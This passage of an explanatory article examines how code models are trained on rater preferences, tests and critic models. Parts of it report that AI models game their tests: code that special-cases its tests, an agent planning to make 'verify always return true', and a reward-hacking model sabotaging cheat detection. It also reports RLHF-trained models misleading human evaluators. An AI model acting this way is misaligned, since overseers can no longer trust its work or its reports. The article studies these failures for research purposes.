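That dataset contained no code, so the unfiltered figure for code could be higher or lower. But low raw agreement is common. In NVIDIA's original *HelpSteer2* (2024), the initial kappa for helpfulness ratings was 0.465, and the project eventually discarded about half of all annotations. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, another general dataset. MultiPref's raters disagreed about the winner in roughly 39% of pairs, even after the researchers excluded cases with only ties or slight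 preferences.

Kappa also isn't quite the right measure for this purpose. Two raters who choose −1 and 1 disagree about which program is better, but kappa counts them as no further apart than two who prefer the same program and choose −3 and −1. The first disagreement matters far more for training a reward model because it reverses the label.

Removing disputed pairs is a reasonable way to get cleaner training data. Some disputes come from carelessness, like the comment about the scrambling program. Others reflect real differences of taste, and removing those pairs means the reward model learns mostly from questions on which developers already agree.

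*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) measures how much experts' preferences differ. Three experts compared 2,944 pairs of Python programs. Both programs in each pair were meant to work, and they differed mainly in one respect, such as the amount of commenting. Each expert rated every pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if they had chosen ratings at random. The average difference was lowest for readability, at 1.49, and highest for commenting, at 1.93.

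In one pair, both programs compute Fibonacci numbers in the same way, but one has a single comment and the other explains almost every step. Two experts gave the pair a 1 and the third gave it a 5. None of them was wrong, because they were instructed to go by their own working experience. NVIDIA's raters were instead told to look for sufficient comments. Such a rule can raise agreement without changing the raters' own preferences, so high agreement may show only that they read the rule in the same way.

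### What experience adds

There is little direct evidence that professional developers judge code better than casual online crowd workers, though it seems obvious that they should, since somebody who has never seen an SQL injection is unlikely to spot one. Much of the evidence that people cite for expertise is really about careful management.

For example, in an earlier paper, Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained on three older datasets, two of which relied on crowd workers or volunteers, scored no more than 60% on a set of hard comparisons. Training on HelpSteer2 raised the score above 80%. HelpSteer2 had stricter quality control and several raters per response, but it excluded code, so this result can't show how much raters' programming experience helps.

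Running the code may make up for some of a rater's lack of experience, at least for websites and games, where many faults are visible on the screen, though security holes usually aren't. We can't tell from the votes on BigCodeArena how large this effect is, because the voters weren't a random crowd. Zhuo and colleagues advertised in open-source communities and recruited 15 volunteers with programming expertise.

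A project can also accept raters of mixed skill and learn whom to trust. Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, asked ten students, from beginners to experts, to mark faulty lines in programs. Questions with known answers revealed how often each student was right. If a student is right with probability *p*, the method weights that student's vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), adds the weight for "correct" and subtracts it for "wrong":

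probability that the line is correct = σ(sum of the weighted votes)

Suppose two students who are right 60% of the time approve a line, and one who is right 90% of the time rejects it. The sum is 0.41 + 0.41 − 2.20, or −1.39, which gives a probability of 0.2, so the one reliable student outweighs the other two. This assumes the students make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for a subtle bug that most beginners would miss.

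Training a set of small, older models on these judgements raised their first-attempt success rate on HumanEval problems by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The experiment used 15 programming problems per model and did not compare the students with professionals, so it is weak evidence on whether raters' experience matters.

The case for expert developers therefore rests mostly on common sense. It still has some weight, especially for maintainability, since a person may need to have taken over somebody else's code to know what causes trouble later. But a job title doesn't guarantee careful reading. Mokhova and colleagues also tested their applicants, who had to identify which program in each of eight pairs had more comments, more separate parts or greater computational complexity. Only those who got every answer right could take part.

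### Who does the work

About 25% of HelpSteer3's code raters were in the United States, 20% in India, 15% in Egypt and 7% in Canada. The science raters were more concentrated, with 59% in the United States. Scale AI sets pay according to the project, the skills it requires and the local cost of living, so developers in different countries can earn different amounts for the same work. The HelpSteer3 paper gives no hourly rate.

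Academic groups often hire through general freelance sites. Mokhova and colleagues recruited their 73 raters on Prolific, and 27 of them rated about 176 pairs each. AI companies hire both directly and through suppliers. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists despite having the strongest models, and took this as a sign that human data remained valuable. That is a fair inference about specialist work in general, but it doesn't show that the companies were buying preference pairs, since specialists can also write problems, tests or model answers.

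In recent research projects, developers do more than choose between two snippets. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents resolve whole software issues, three full-time professionals checked an AI judge's verdicts. They read the issue description, a reference solution, the agent's changes and the logs from running them. For the complete tasks, they then used a rubric (a written list of criteria) to score the work from 0 to 2 on each of six dimensions. They reviewed about one task an hour.

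At one hour per rating, three ratings for each of HelpSteer3's 8,857 code pairs would take 26,571 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. A project that moves from rating snippets to rating whole changes therefore has to accept far fewer labels or pay far more for them. To get more from each hour, a project can have developers write rubrics or tests, which can score thousands of later programs, rather than label pairs one at a time.

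Developers may also judge reviews of code, as OpenAI's contractors did in 2024 for its research on models that criticise code. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 comments from AI reviewers into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Each pair of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. Experts therefore still disagree when the task is more elaborate, even on a question that sounds factual, such as whether a comment has found a bug.

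These projects show what the newer work looks like, but not how much of the commercial market it makes up. Companies that train the leading models rarely publish their rater instructions in as much detail as NVIDIA did.

### Labels that developers give in passing

Developers also judge code as part of their normal work, when they accept, ignore or partly rewrite a coding tool's completions. The company that makes the tool can record these reactions, which come from people who know the project and have to work with the resulting code.

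Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) explains why learning from developers' behaviour appealed to the company. A hired rater might need a whole day to understand a million-line codebase well enough to label a single suggestion. Asking working developers to choose between two suggestions would interrupt them. Completion tools have to handle unfinished code, with half-written functions and missing imports, but such code rarely appears in public repositories.

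The company recorded the contents of the project and the sequence of text changes in the editor, using its own developers and users who had agreed to take part. It trained a reward model on this data and then trained its completion model against it. It claimed that this improved the completion model as much as doubling its size would, but it measured this itself, on an internal benchmark, with a 2024 model. In its post, the company acknowledges that raw records of keystrokes and mouse movements are mostly noise, but it doesn't explain how the reward model turned actions into scores.

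A deeper problem is that developers accept or reject suggestions for many reasons. A developer who never expects an empty list may accept the version of `average` from the previous section that crashes on one, and the record will look the same as if the code had been right. The function with the SQL injection vulnerability would also pass a quick glance. Developers are more likely to accept code that looks plausible, is short enough to check and arrives before they have typed the line themselves. They may reject a suggestion only because it appeared at a bad moment.

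Edits provide more information, but they are ambiguous too. If a developer accepts a function and immediately renames `x` to `user_name`, the change is good evidence about readability. If the developer deletes the function an hour later, it may have been faulty, or the plan may have changed. Keeping the function is only weak evidence that it is good, since a slow query may go unnoticed until the table grows. Some researchers turn merged commits into preference pairs of old and new code, but these are also ambiguous, because a change can reflect a new requirement rather than a flaw in the old version.

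HelpSteer3 includes a more deliberate kind of edit. Besides the preference pairs, NVIDIA collected 14,461 responses that raters revised based on written feedback. Each revision comes with a stated reason, which keystroke logs don't include. However, the rater is working on a stranger's request and will never have to maintain the code.

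## Does preference training give better code than passing tests alone?

Every kind of label in the previous section requires a developer's attention, while an automatic test requires none once somebody has written it. A computer can run the test on millions of programs and will almost always give the same result for the same program. Most reinforcement learning on code therefore uses tests instead of raters to provide the reward. Preference training is worth the developers' time only if it improves something that training on tests doesn't.

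### How a test becomes a reward

The model being trained writes a program, an isolated computer runs it against the tests, and the result becomes the reward. In a strict version, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A softer version uses the pass rate, the share of tests that pass, which *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) calls one of the most widely used rewards in the field. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) considers running the code the most faithful reward for programs written from a description, wherever a compiler or tests are available.

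A popular way to train on such rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the value model that PPO needs. The policy writes a group of programs for the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each program's reward with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight programs pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58.

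If all eight programs fail, every reward equals the mean, and the policy learns nothing from that problem. The survey describes this sparse feedback as the main difficulty with test rewards. The policy also learns nothing when all eight pass, even if one is clear and another is convoluted. In a mixed group, the two passing programs both get 1.73, however they are written. The email function from the first section would pass a test that used two ordinary names, despite its SQL injection vulnerability and its variable called `x`.

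### Code without usable tests

Rewarding a model for passing tests requires code that can run. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), whose *Themis* project studies reward models for code, argue that this restricts training to an unusual kind of program, because code that doesn't depend on other files or libraries is very rare. In languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, which compile whole modules at once, a single file often can't run on its own.

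Somebody also has to write the tests. Language models can do it, but many methods choose the expected output by checking where a model's own answers agree. If most of those answers share a mistake, the test will require the wrong output.

Teams can get around these problems with enough work. DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark that Kadam used, has hand-written checks for each of its 113 tasks across 91 repositories. An independent judge disputed their results in 1.4% of runs, compared with 32.4% for SWE-bench Pro, which reuses each project's existing tests.

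Tests can be too weak or too strict. When researchers gave the HumanEval problems 80 times as many tests, models' measured success fell by as much as 28.9%, which means many programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests developers submit with a change often check for that particular change and can reject a different solution that works equally well.

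Even the best-known benchmark for coding agents, SWE-bench Verified, has tests that reject correct solutions. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An audit of tasks that models often failed found such tests in at least 59.4% of them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Used as a training reward, such tests would penalize a model for writing correct code.

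A formal proof is a stronger check than any set of tests because it can confirm that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. A specification for `average` would have to define what happens with an empty list, and a program that got that case wrong could not pass. But a proof covers only what the specification states, and a function is no harder to verify when it is named `f` than when it has a descriptive name like `unique_emails`.

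### Passing without solving the problem

This version of `average` passes a suite that checks only the lists 1, 2, 3 and 10, 20:

```python
def average(values):
    return {(1, 2, 3): 2, (10, 20): 15}[tuple(values)]
```

Code that special-cases the lists in its tests can pass them and fail on every other list. A model that can see or guess its tests can earn the full reward this way, and models do. Kadam cites a benchmark built to catch such special-casing, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. During a frontier model's training run, an agent planned to "circumvent the tests by making verify always return true".

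In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks whose tests were open to those tricks. One trick was to end the program with a code that signals success before any test could fail. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, and it sometimes tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Because the researchers supplied the tricks, the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

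A developer who saw the lookup table above would reject it immediately, which is one argument for adding human judgement to the tests. However, a reward model used in place of the developer can also give bad code a high score.

### What reviewers reject

Some of the most direct evidence on what tests miss comes from *Research Update* (2025), which describes a small early study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its solutions and judged that none was fit to merge into the project without changes.

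Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so that result is less bad than it sounds. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke rules on formatting or types, but both projects are unusually strict about these things. The staff estimated that each of the four would take about 26 minutes to fix. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours for an average task, so the agent's work was still useful.

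In a later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches people had written.

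The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches. Since all of these had once been good enough to merge, METR treated 68% as the highest score to expect and divided the models' results by it. For example, if the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

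Some of the rejected patches passed the tests but didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in quality. So code quality can improve even when test scores barely change.

METR doesn't think this was the best the models could do. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. The maintainers couldn't use the projects' usual automatic checks. Some of their complaints were about formatting, which a formatter can fix without a human rater.

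The newest model in that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now over a year old. Kadam tested more recent models on FrontierCode, a benchmark that adds a quality rubric to its tests. Counting quality lowered the frontier models' scores by only 1.25 to 7.59 points. A language model applied the rubric, so the result isn't directly comparable with the maintainers' decisions, but it suggests that the gap on a single task has narrowed. Results are worse when agents build on their own work. In SlopCodeBench, another benchmark in Kadam's review, agents repeatedly extended the same program, and its structure deteriorated in 77% of runs.

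None of these studies compares tests with preferences as ways to train a model. The companies behind the Claude and GPT models use both, so the faults that maintainers found remained after preference training. The studies show that the models' code can still be improved, but not whether more preference data would improve it.

### Teaching a reward model about more than correctness

Themis is a public attempt to build a reward model that scores code on more than whether it passes tests. Paul and colleagues assembled more than 350,000 preference pairs in eight programming languages, covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security.

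Many pairs come from commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. A commit gives two versions of the same file, and the researchers treat the later one as better. Since some changes only reflect a new requirement, the team filtered the commits in several steps:

1. They kept changes to a single file and trained a small classifier for each quality to find the relevant commits.
2. They kept only changes that had become part of the project through a review and that nobody had later undone, from projects with some sign of good practice, such as at least five contributors.
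3. They had several large models read each change and dropped it unless the models agreed that it had one clear purpose.
4. They had a model write a request to which both versions could be an answer.

A commit that only renames variables becomes a pair about readability. Other pairs come from programming contests or from inserting bugs into good code.

The reward models are versions of the open model Qwen3, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned with the Bradley–Terry loss. For most pairs, an instruction names the quality to judge, so the same model can score a program highly for speed and poorly for readability. Two additional loss terms stabilize training. The first keeps the model able to write the better program as well as score it. The second pulls the average of each pair's scores towards zero, because the Bradley–Terry loss alone does not fix that average.

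The team tested over 40 reward models on a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of programs. The table shows how often each model scored the better program higher, where guessing would get 50%. Athene-RM-70B had the best average among the older models. AceCodeRM-32B was trained on test results. The last column shows a Themis model with 8 billion parameters that was trained only on the pairs about correctness.

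| Quality | Themis, 32B | Athene-RM-70B | AceCodeRM-32B | Themis, 8B, correctness pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 94.3 | 87.7 | 73.7 | 90.3 |
| Speed | 85.0 | 67.1 | 57.9 | 58.8 |
| Memory use | 95.2 | 77.2 | 40.5 | 70.1 |
| Readability and maintainability | 87.6 | 75.5 | 46.4 | 62.3 |
| Security | 94.6 | 78.3 | 49.6 | 75.6 |

On readability, AceCodeRM did slightly worse than guessing. The Themis model trained only on correctness reached 62.3%, while the same model trained on all the pairs reached 86.1%. Learning which program works therefore does little to help a model judge which one is easier to read, and the broader pairs contain information that test results lack.

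The lead over older models is harder to interpret, because the benchmark and the training data were mined with the same method. By my count from the published breakdown, about nine in ten of the readability questions come from commits that went through the same steps as the training pairs. As a precaution, the team used training commits from before March 2019 and took the benchmark's commits from later dates and different repositories, but both sets still contain the same kind of change, chosen and described in the same way. The smallest Themis model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 78.8% on readability, above the 75.5% of a model more than a hundred times its size. That result may come from good data or from familiarity with the style of question.

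A test on outside data gives some support to the second explanation. The team had reward models rank 40 solutions to each of a set of contest problems, then measured how well fully correct solutions were represented among the ten highest-scoring. Themis with 8 billion parameters scored 95.3% for C++ and 96.3% for Python. CodeScaler-8B, another group's reward model for code, scored 94.7% and 96.4%, although it had been more than ten points behind on the Themis benchmark. The test measured only correctness, so it doesn't show whether the lead on readability would hold on other data.

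The ranking test also shows that accuracy on pairs may be a poor measure of a reward model's usefulness. Athene-RM-70B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B were almost equally accurate on pairs about correctness, at 87.7% and 87.3%. When ranking 40 solutions, Skywork scored about 91% and Athene between 25% and 29%. A model that overrates one bad program may get only one pair wrong, but that program can rise to the top of a long list. Reinforcement learning selects for such programs much more strongly than any ranking test does.

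### Paying for quality during training

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, report the most encouraging training result. They combined several analyzers into one tool that looks for faults such as unused code, missing type hints, weak encryption and wasteful loops. Each fault has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical problem, and the tool adds the weights up to a total, W:

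quality = 1 / (1 + W)

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

Three small open models were trained on 200 Python problems, once with the quality term and once without. For one of them, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, expert evaluators compared solutions from the two versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the version trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. Its solutions were also shorter on average, so length doesn't explain the preference.

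The reward here came from an analyzer, and people's preferences served only as a check. The result is evidence that a reward for quality can lead to code that people like better, but it isn't evidence for preference training.

The evaluators may have preferred the Qwen version trained for quality partly because its code worked more often. It passed 69% of the tests on new problems, compared with 57% for the other version. In the OLMo model, the smallest of the three, the share of tests passed fell from 30.5% to 21.7%. The paper's conclusion that correctness didn't suffer overlooks this drop.

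Such a fall is unsurprising, because the formula can give a program that fails every test a higher reward than a correct one. A correct program with one medium-severity fault (weight 2.5) has a quality of 0.29 and a reward of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14, or 0.64. A program that fails every test but in which the analyzer finds no faults gets 0.2 + 0 + 0.5, or 0.70.

Training produces worse code when the reward has no term for correctness. Kadam describes a reinforcement learning experiment in which the policy, rewarded for quality alone, learned to write empty programs or only comments. Almost empty output scores 100% on one common measure of maintainability. In another study, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied a security analyzer. Reward models have a different weakness, a bias toward length. In a study of ordinary text, a reward for length alone reproduced most of the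 gains from RLHF. A reward model for readability could have this bias too, and Kadam found no study of code that had ruled it out.

The usual remedy is a gate, which rewards quality only if the program passes its tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends gating preference rewards too, and using them only for secondary goals.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes several ways to combine correctness with speed in the reward. Some give every failing program the lowest reward, however fast it is, while others blend the two, so a fast program that is wrong still gets some credit. One design of the first kind is flawed because a correct but slow program can get the same reward as a failing one.

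A gate also needs tests, which is a problem for the whole approach. Paul and colleagues want reward models partly because so much code can't be run. For that code, the reward model has to judge correctness as well as everything else, with no tests to catch its mistakes. Kadam cites a study in which a reward model that scored programs step by step, without running them, was no better than random scoring at picking the best of several samples.

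### A comparison at equal cost

A training method should beat best-of-n sampling, which is simpler. Kadam tested this on two Gemma 4 models, with 31 and 26 billion parameters. The baseline was best-of-4, which drew four samples and kept one that passed the visible tests and had few analyzer warnings. Kadam also trained the same models with DPO on pairs of passing programs, where the preferred program had fewer warnings, and separately with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests with no warnings. The trained models also drew four samples, so all three methods had the same budget for generating code.

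| Gemma 4 31B | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | AI judge's score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, no extra training | 19.2 | 4.48 |
| With DPO | 15.1 | 4.51 |
| With reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 4.51 |

Training clearly reduced the warnings but improved little else. Pooled over the models, human ratings on the same five-point scale rose by 0.02 with DPO and 0.07 with reinforcement learning, both well within the margin of error of about 0.26. Correctness also didn't change measurably on programming contests held after the models' training data ended.

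This result may be consistent with the 78.6%, because Robeyns and Aitchison compared single samples from a much smaller model and their reference didn't use an analyzer, while Kadam's reference had already used one to discard the worst samples. Training on a quality score may only give the same benefit as selecting among samples after they are generated. It would still be useful, because a trained model can need just one sample where selection needs four.

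Kadam also tested 66 published techniques for improving code, ten of them training methods, on the 31-billion-parameter model. Only one beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the margin of error, and 22 did worse. With 66 comparisons, about two would be expected to win by chance. The comparison put the training methods at more of a disadvantage than the other techniques, because best-of-n made about 4.2 calls to the model per problem and most of the trained models made one. Three of the ten training methods beat best-of-2 on every measure they targeted, though Kadam didn't test whether those differences could be due to chance.

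The choice of measure made a large difference. Of 29 techniques aimed at security, 23 produced code that triggered fewer warnings from a security detector than best-of-n did, but only six produced more code that both worked and passed real security tests.

### What would settle the question

In all of these training experiments, an analyzer judged the quality of the code. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only five used a reward model to train for readability or maintainability, and only one used a human signal. Only 15 of the 124 studies of training methods measured any quality other than correctness and the one they aimed to improve. According to Kadam, few studies both count quality only when the code passes its tests and judge the result with a different measure from the one used in training. Paul and colleagues tested Themis's suitability for training indirectly, by having it rank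 solutions and judge programs altered to fool it.

This gap is less serious for speed and security, because timers and simulated attacks can measure much of what a rater would judge. For readability, it leaves the central claim with little support. Reviewers care about things that tests miss, and a reward model trained on the right pairs can often identify which version of a file developers kept. But a model that can choose between two existing programs may still be a poor guide for writing new ones. The reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also ranked responses reasonably well, until a policy was optimized against them and began to exploit their errors.

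A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same tests and give one an additional reward, from a model like Themis, for programs that pass. Maintainers would then review patches from both copies without knowing which was which, alongside patches chosen by best-of-n using the same amount of compute. If they merged more patches from the copy with the additional reward than from either alternative, preferences would have added something that tests and sampling had not. For now, it is reasonable to expect preference training to make code more readable, but a team that relies on it should have its own developers read the output.

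## What do human raters miss, and can AI critics help them?

Having developers review a model's code helps only if they notice its faults. If they miss one, the faulty program gets the same reward as a correct one because it looks correct to them.

Suppose a model answers a prompt with a correct program 30% of the time, a program with an obvious bug 60% of the time, and one with a well-hidden bug 10% of the time. Raters reject the obvious bug but can't tell the hidden one from a correct program. The reward model therefore learns to give both of those a score of 2 and the obvious bug a 0. With β = 1, the ideal policy under RLHF changes the mix like this:

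| Program | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 62% |
| Obvious bug | 60% | 17% |
| Hidden bug | 10% | 21% |

After training, the model is right twice as often, but it also writes hidden bugs twice as often. A rater would have approved one in seven of its wrong programs before training and would now approve more than half of them. The raters are just as careful, but training has removed most of the bugs they could catch. More labels from the same raters wouldn't help, because they would miss the same hidden bugs. And if a program with a hidden bug looks better than the correct one, perhaps because it is shorter and skips an awkward case, it will score higher, and training will make it more common relative to the correct one too.

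### Ten students with ten minutes per program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people. For the programming half of their study, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, on solutions to algorithmic problems from the APPS benchmark. They then wanted to train it on human approval, but had too few human judgements of programs to build a reward model. In a pilot, their evaluators usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the team instead set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, not far below the 0.63 between evaluators.

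Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. The team counted a program as truly correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, while actual correctness barely rose. Their error rate in judging the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, they approved 29.6% of the earlier version's programs and 47.9% of the later version's. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

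The later version's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

The training used no human labels, so this is partly another case of a model exploiting weak tests. The new finding is that the exploitation carried over to human checking, as the model's programs also passed tests that the students wrote and the model had never seen.

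Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect may come from bugs in the experiment. The training code cut every prompt to 384 tokens, which removed the end of about a third of the programming problems. It also limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, which favours dense code that any rater would find hard to read. Wen's team replied that such restrictions are realistic, but their paper hadn't mentioned them.

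Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the part of the study in which a model answers questions about a story. The flaws there were worse than in the programming part, because the model usually saw too little of the story to find the answer and the reward model saw none of it. When they used the full stories, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. This badly weakens the question-answering result. The programming result is harder to judge, because they didn't repeat the programming training or any of the human evaluations.

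In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing all the tests. Correctness improved, and the rise in wrongly approved programs was much smaller. If the control had the same length limits, which seems likely, truncation can't be the whole explanation. The study still used a small model from 2024 and ten evaluators, and the size of the effect could be very different in a current model. Chandna and colleagues accept the general point that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

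### CriticGPT

Raters would miss fewer faults if they had more time, but this would cost more. Another option is to give them a critic, a model that writes out the faults it finds in a response. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) showed that people found more flaws in summaries with such help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to code. They trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, and compared it with the people who labelled ChatGPT's training data.

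These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review, five times as long as Wen's students were allowed, and could run the code and look things up. The programs they reviewed were short answers from ChatGPT, with no other files to consult.

For most of the training data, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into one of ChatGPT's answers, then described it as if they had just caught it in a code review. Contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't enforce this strictly.

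The procedure uses planted bugs because critiques are themselves hard to rate. A contractor who reads a critique of ordinary code may be unable to check an obscure claim in it, and won't know which serious bugs it missed. When the code has a planted bug, the contractor can at least check whether the critique found it. Contractors agreed much more often about which critique was better when they had a planted bug to refer to. Critics that the team trained without planted bugs did far worse.

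The rest of the training is ordinary RLHF, except that people rate critiques instead of programs. The contractor who planted the bug compares three of the model's critiques with their own description of the bug. They rate each from 1 to 7 on whether it found the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it included trivial complaints or invented bugs, and how good it was overall. The overall ratings train a reward model, which PPO uses to train the critic.

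When the critic is in use, a search adds to this. It makes the critic quote a passage of the program and comment on it, keeps the most promising continuations, and repeats. From 28 candidate critiques, it picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

where a larger λ favours longer critiques.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ChatGPT when simply prompted for a critique. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring errors, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. A contractor had already spotted each of these natural errors during ordinary labelling, so the comparison somewhat favoured people. Neither set includes natural errors that every person had missed, which matter most for the blind-spot problem.

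McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors did poorly. The most important is that they wrote fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library, and some of the planted bugs were very hard to find. The team is confident it could have found people who would beat the models, but it tested the workforce it had.

That workforce evidently missed many problems in other data too. The team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the example with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person reviewed flawless-rated examples without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The critic had selected the suspicious examples in the first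 group, so the difference doesn't measure only how much the critiques helped reviewers.

### What a longer list of faults costs

One of the published examples shows the critic at its best and at its worst. A function is meant to open files only inside the folder `/safedir`, and it checks this with

```python
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
```

CriticGPT flagged this as insecure. A file in a neighbouring folder called `/safedir2` would also pass, because its path starts with the same letters. Readers easily miss this kind of fault. But the critique also included a considerably exaggerated warning that opening the file in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities.

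The models invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but its rate was still high. A critic that makes more claims is more likely to find a real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. In the data that contained both model and human critiques, the models' averaged 310 tokens and the humans' 126. In preference labelling, a rater who believes an invented bug can end up choosing the worse program.

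McAleese and colleagues then had contractors work with the critic. Each contractor opened a review form with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, and could keep, delete, edit or add to them. These teams wrote more complete reviews than people alone. Their reviews also included fewer invented bugs than the critic's own, because contractors often deleted its comments. Checking a comment that names a line and a fault is easier than searching the whole program for a hidden bug. Some false claims still survived, and the teams invented more bugs than unaided people did.

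Raters preferred the teams' reviews to those of unaided people 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone. By this measure, adding a person to CriticGPT did not detectably improve the reviews.

These results concern the quality of reviews, but raters who produce training data usually have to choose the better of two programs. In a side experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard competition problem was correct, without running either. An early version of the critic didn't help them significantly. The team had needed many samples to find a correct solution to problems this hard, while the critic made only one attempt at each critique and couldn't find the bugs either. The team also didn't test the critic's effect on training directly, because training a code model on labels made with and without it was too expensive. Instead, they assumed that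 catching more bugs leads to better labels and better models, though they acknowledged that this could fail if the critic brings consistent biases of its own.

### Rewarding advice that works

CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its critiques, so a convincing critique of an imaginary bug could still get a good rating. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces human judgement with test results. Its critic, CTRL, reads a program and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A second model then uses this critique to revise the program. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't.

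The team first gave the critic test results while it wrote example critiques, then fine-tuned it to write similar ones without them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The critic's reward is 0 if it reports a bug in a correct program and the second model breaks the program while trying to fix it, so invented bugs can be penalized without a human rater.

The reinforcement learning made the difference here. After the fine-tuning alone, revisions turned 3.03% of all solutions from right to wrong. After the full training, the figure was 0.85%. With Qwen2.5-Coder writing and revising the programs, the share of CodeContests problems solved went as follows:

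| Feedback | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.88% |
| The same model's own critique, without special training | 8.36% |
| CTRL, one round | 11.76% |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24% |

The critic also helped the stronger GPT-4o, raising its score from 20.61% to 25.45% over five rounds. Current models score far higher, and on two other benchmarks the gains were only one to three points after one round. Still, the results are useful evidence that a critic can help a model that programs better than the critic does.

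Like other methods trained on test rewards, CTRL needs usable tests and learns nothing about readability. On one benchmark, the share of programs that ran out of time rose from 10.54% to 16.61%, even though more programs passed overall. Advice that lets another model repair a program may not help a person much in choosing between two programs, and Xie and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

### Critics at work in the laboratories

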